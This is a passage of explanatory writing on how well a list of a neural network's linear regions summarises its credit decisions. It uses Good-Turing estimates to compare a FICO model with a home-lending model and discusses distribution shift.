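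A better test is how often a new input falls in a region that is missing from the list. The standard Good-Turing method estimates this probability as the share of training examples that are alone in their region. Sudjianto and colleagues' network for the FICO credit data had 7,423 regions for about 7,900 training examples. Each region contains at least one example, which leaves only about 477 others, so at least 6,946 regions contain exactly one. The estimated chance that a new applicant falls in an unlisted region is therefore at least about 88%, even if new applicants resemble the old ones.

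In the home-lending network, by contrast, at most 14 of the 62 regions contained only one example, and the largest contained 2,303. The chance that a new borrower like those in the data falls in an unlisted region is therefore well under 1%, so the list of regions is a fair summary of how the network treats such borrowers.

The defence works for explaining decisions one at a time, because a program can add a missing region when an input reaches it. It doesn't work for general claims, such as "a higher income never counts against an applicant", because an exception may lie in a region that nobody has listed.

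New inputs may also differ from the old ones. Lipton notes that people can improve their credit scores by requesting higher credit limits while keeping their spending constant. If many applicants do this, the network will receive combinations of limits and spending that were rare in its training data. A lender who relies on a list of regions should therefore keep measuring how many recent applicants fall outside the listed regions.
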